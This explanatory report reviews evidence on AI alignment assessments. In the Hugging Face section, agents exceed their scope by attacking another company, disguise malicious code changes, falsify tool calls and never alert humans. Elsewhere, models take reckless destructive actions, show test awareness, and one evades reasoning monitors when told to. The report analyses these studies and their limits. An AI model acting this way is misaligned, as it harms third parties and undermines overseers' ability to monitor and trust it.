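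The steering also reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness, so the modest increase in misbehaviour may understate how much the model's suspicion affects its behaviour. Anthropic ran similar experiments on two later models. Steering made alignment slightly worse in Claude Mythos Preview, and it increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The repeated results are less likely to be due to chance, but Anthropic ran all three experiments with much the same method.

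### Awareness of breaking rules

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic investigated whether the model understood that these actions were wrong. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that the actions were transgressive while it took them.

This affects the remedy, since teaching a model the rules won't help if it already knows them. But "aware" may be too strong a word. Some deception probes turned out to detect an instruction to lie, and a transgression feature might also activate only because the text describes a broken rule. A better test of the feature's role would be to suppress it and check whether the model becomes more or less reckless.

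Anthropic also experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. This shows that the tools were used, but not that they found problems other methods would have missed.

### Weight in release decisions

These findings seem to have served mainly as supporting evidence. In the behavioural tests, Anthropic still rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models. The company's overall safety conclusions often rely on comparison with a previous model. For example, the main conclusion of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, is that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model.

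Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar argument. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating every test, but if Anthropic was too confident about Fable 5, it will also be too confident about Opus 5.

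Measures of test awareness can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model, reports that it wrote about being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Data from Petri, an automated auditor, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong. The company kept its overall assessment of alignment risk at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic also found significantly more written test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

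An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that the card underestimates test awareness and that reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. It also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

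Anthropic has tested one version of the last concern. According to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card (*Section 4b*), researchers checked whether Claude models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. The bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. This makes simple favouritism unlikely in the newer models. The test doesn't address shared blind spots, because two related models could overlook the same problem without favouring each other.

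### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt used the agents' written reasoning to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board, where agents that should have been isolated from one another had cooperated.

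In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face anyway.

The agents' reasoning indicates that they were looking for information about a scorer. They believed that it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned a perfect score. Someone who saw only the attack might conclude that the agents wanted the answers, which they already had.

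A language model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and about 60% as motivated mainly by that interest. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the agents' actions broadly support them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, which would make little sense if they had only wanted their own flags.

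The reasoning also shows that agents often knew the attack was out of scope. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What remained uncertain

Reasoning text can't reveal a cause that the agent doesn't write about. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from the board. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

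Omissions from the written reasoning are also hard to interpret. The agents rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, yet some gave malicious code changes innocent-looking descriptions. They may not have considered human readers, or they may have done so without writing it down. Models often omit planted hints from their reasoning, so the fact that an agent didn't write down an intention is only weak evidence that it had none.

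Researchers could have tested the main explanation by telling new copies of the agents that nobody would check how they got their flags, then seeing whether they still tried to attack other systems. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. For the same reason, they couldn't ask the model for an explanation or examine its activations during a new run. The account of the agents' motives therefore rests on recorded text and actions.

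That text was also difficult to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Sol missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that a code change with an innocent description was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

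Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had. This is a more serious form of the concern about Claude models that evaluate other Claude models.

Some of the reasoning was ambiguous even to people. For one agent, the investigators couldn't tell whether it planned to interfere with its own submission or with the scorer's commands. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They found no agents planning to falsify their reasoning, but they could only find plans the agents had written down.

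### GPT-6 Astra and less informative reasoning

On 3 September 2026, a week after the investigation appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

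OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says the results show that it is important to have auditing methods that examine more than a model's written reasoning.

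According to the newsletter Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, and did about ten times better at this than Sol. Monitoring works best when a model has to write out its steps to do something difficult, and this result suggests that fewer difficult tasks now require this.

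The decline also makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol takes 100 harmful actions and a monitor flags 80, while Astra takes 80 and the monitor flags only half of them, or 40. The number of flags halves even though harmful actions fall by only a fifth. The real distortion may be much smaller, since nobody told Astra to hide anything in these tasks, but we can't tell from the number of flags alone how much less Astra misbehaved.

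OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, making the wording more cautious. The card now states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also makes clearer that OpenAI measures reasoning about graders and monitors only when the model writes it down. The change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no later revision of the finding on monitorability.

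Future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

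Monitoring is already in use. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) describes the GPT-5 system card as the first in which a leading developer explicitly said that it monitored reasoning in real-world use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding this monitoring, and by September it was monitoring all external use of Astra that involved tools. These statements show that the monitors run, but not how much they miss. OpenAI also calls for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning, but these are still an intention, whereas Anthropic has published results from a few.

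### Access and cost

Outside evaluators of a closed model can usually see only the text it produces, so they need the developer's help to use methods that examine the model's internals. They could use prediction decomposition without that help, though none of these assessments did.

Outside assessors may need a developer's permission to use even a model's raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but depended on it for transcripts and free API credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

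A reader who commented on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that accident investigators have. METR itself has proposed that investigations go further, by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

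The available cost figures use different units and cover very different amounts of work.

| Method | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One dot product per response, after training | One concept |
| Steering vector in the *Science* study | Less than a minute on one graphics processor | One concept |
| Attribution graph | One to two hours of a trained person's time, after training a transcoder | One output token |
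| PRISM | 200 estimates, taking about 93 seconds | One patient's risk of stroke |
| METR's investigation | Six days for three people and about $400,000 in API credits | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board |

The API credits were about $300 per transcript, though they also paid for work on the messages. Monitoring the reasoning of a widely used model requires reading far more text. OpenAI says only that its system for Astra has a "significant compute cost". A probe would be much cheaper to run, but it covers only one concept.

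### Selective reporting

Developers usually choose which internal analyses to run and which to publish, and outsiders without the weights can't repeat them. This makes a striking finding in a system card hard to judge. If researchers examine 20 features unrelated to a behaviour, and each has a 5% chance of appearing related by accident, they should expect one to appear related, and a card that describes only that feature will look convincing.

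Readers could better interpret the analyses in a system card if the developer also reported how many had failed. Attribution graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that rate, three informative graphs in a system card would typically mean that about nine others had failed.
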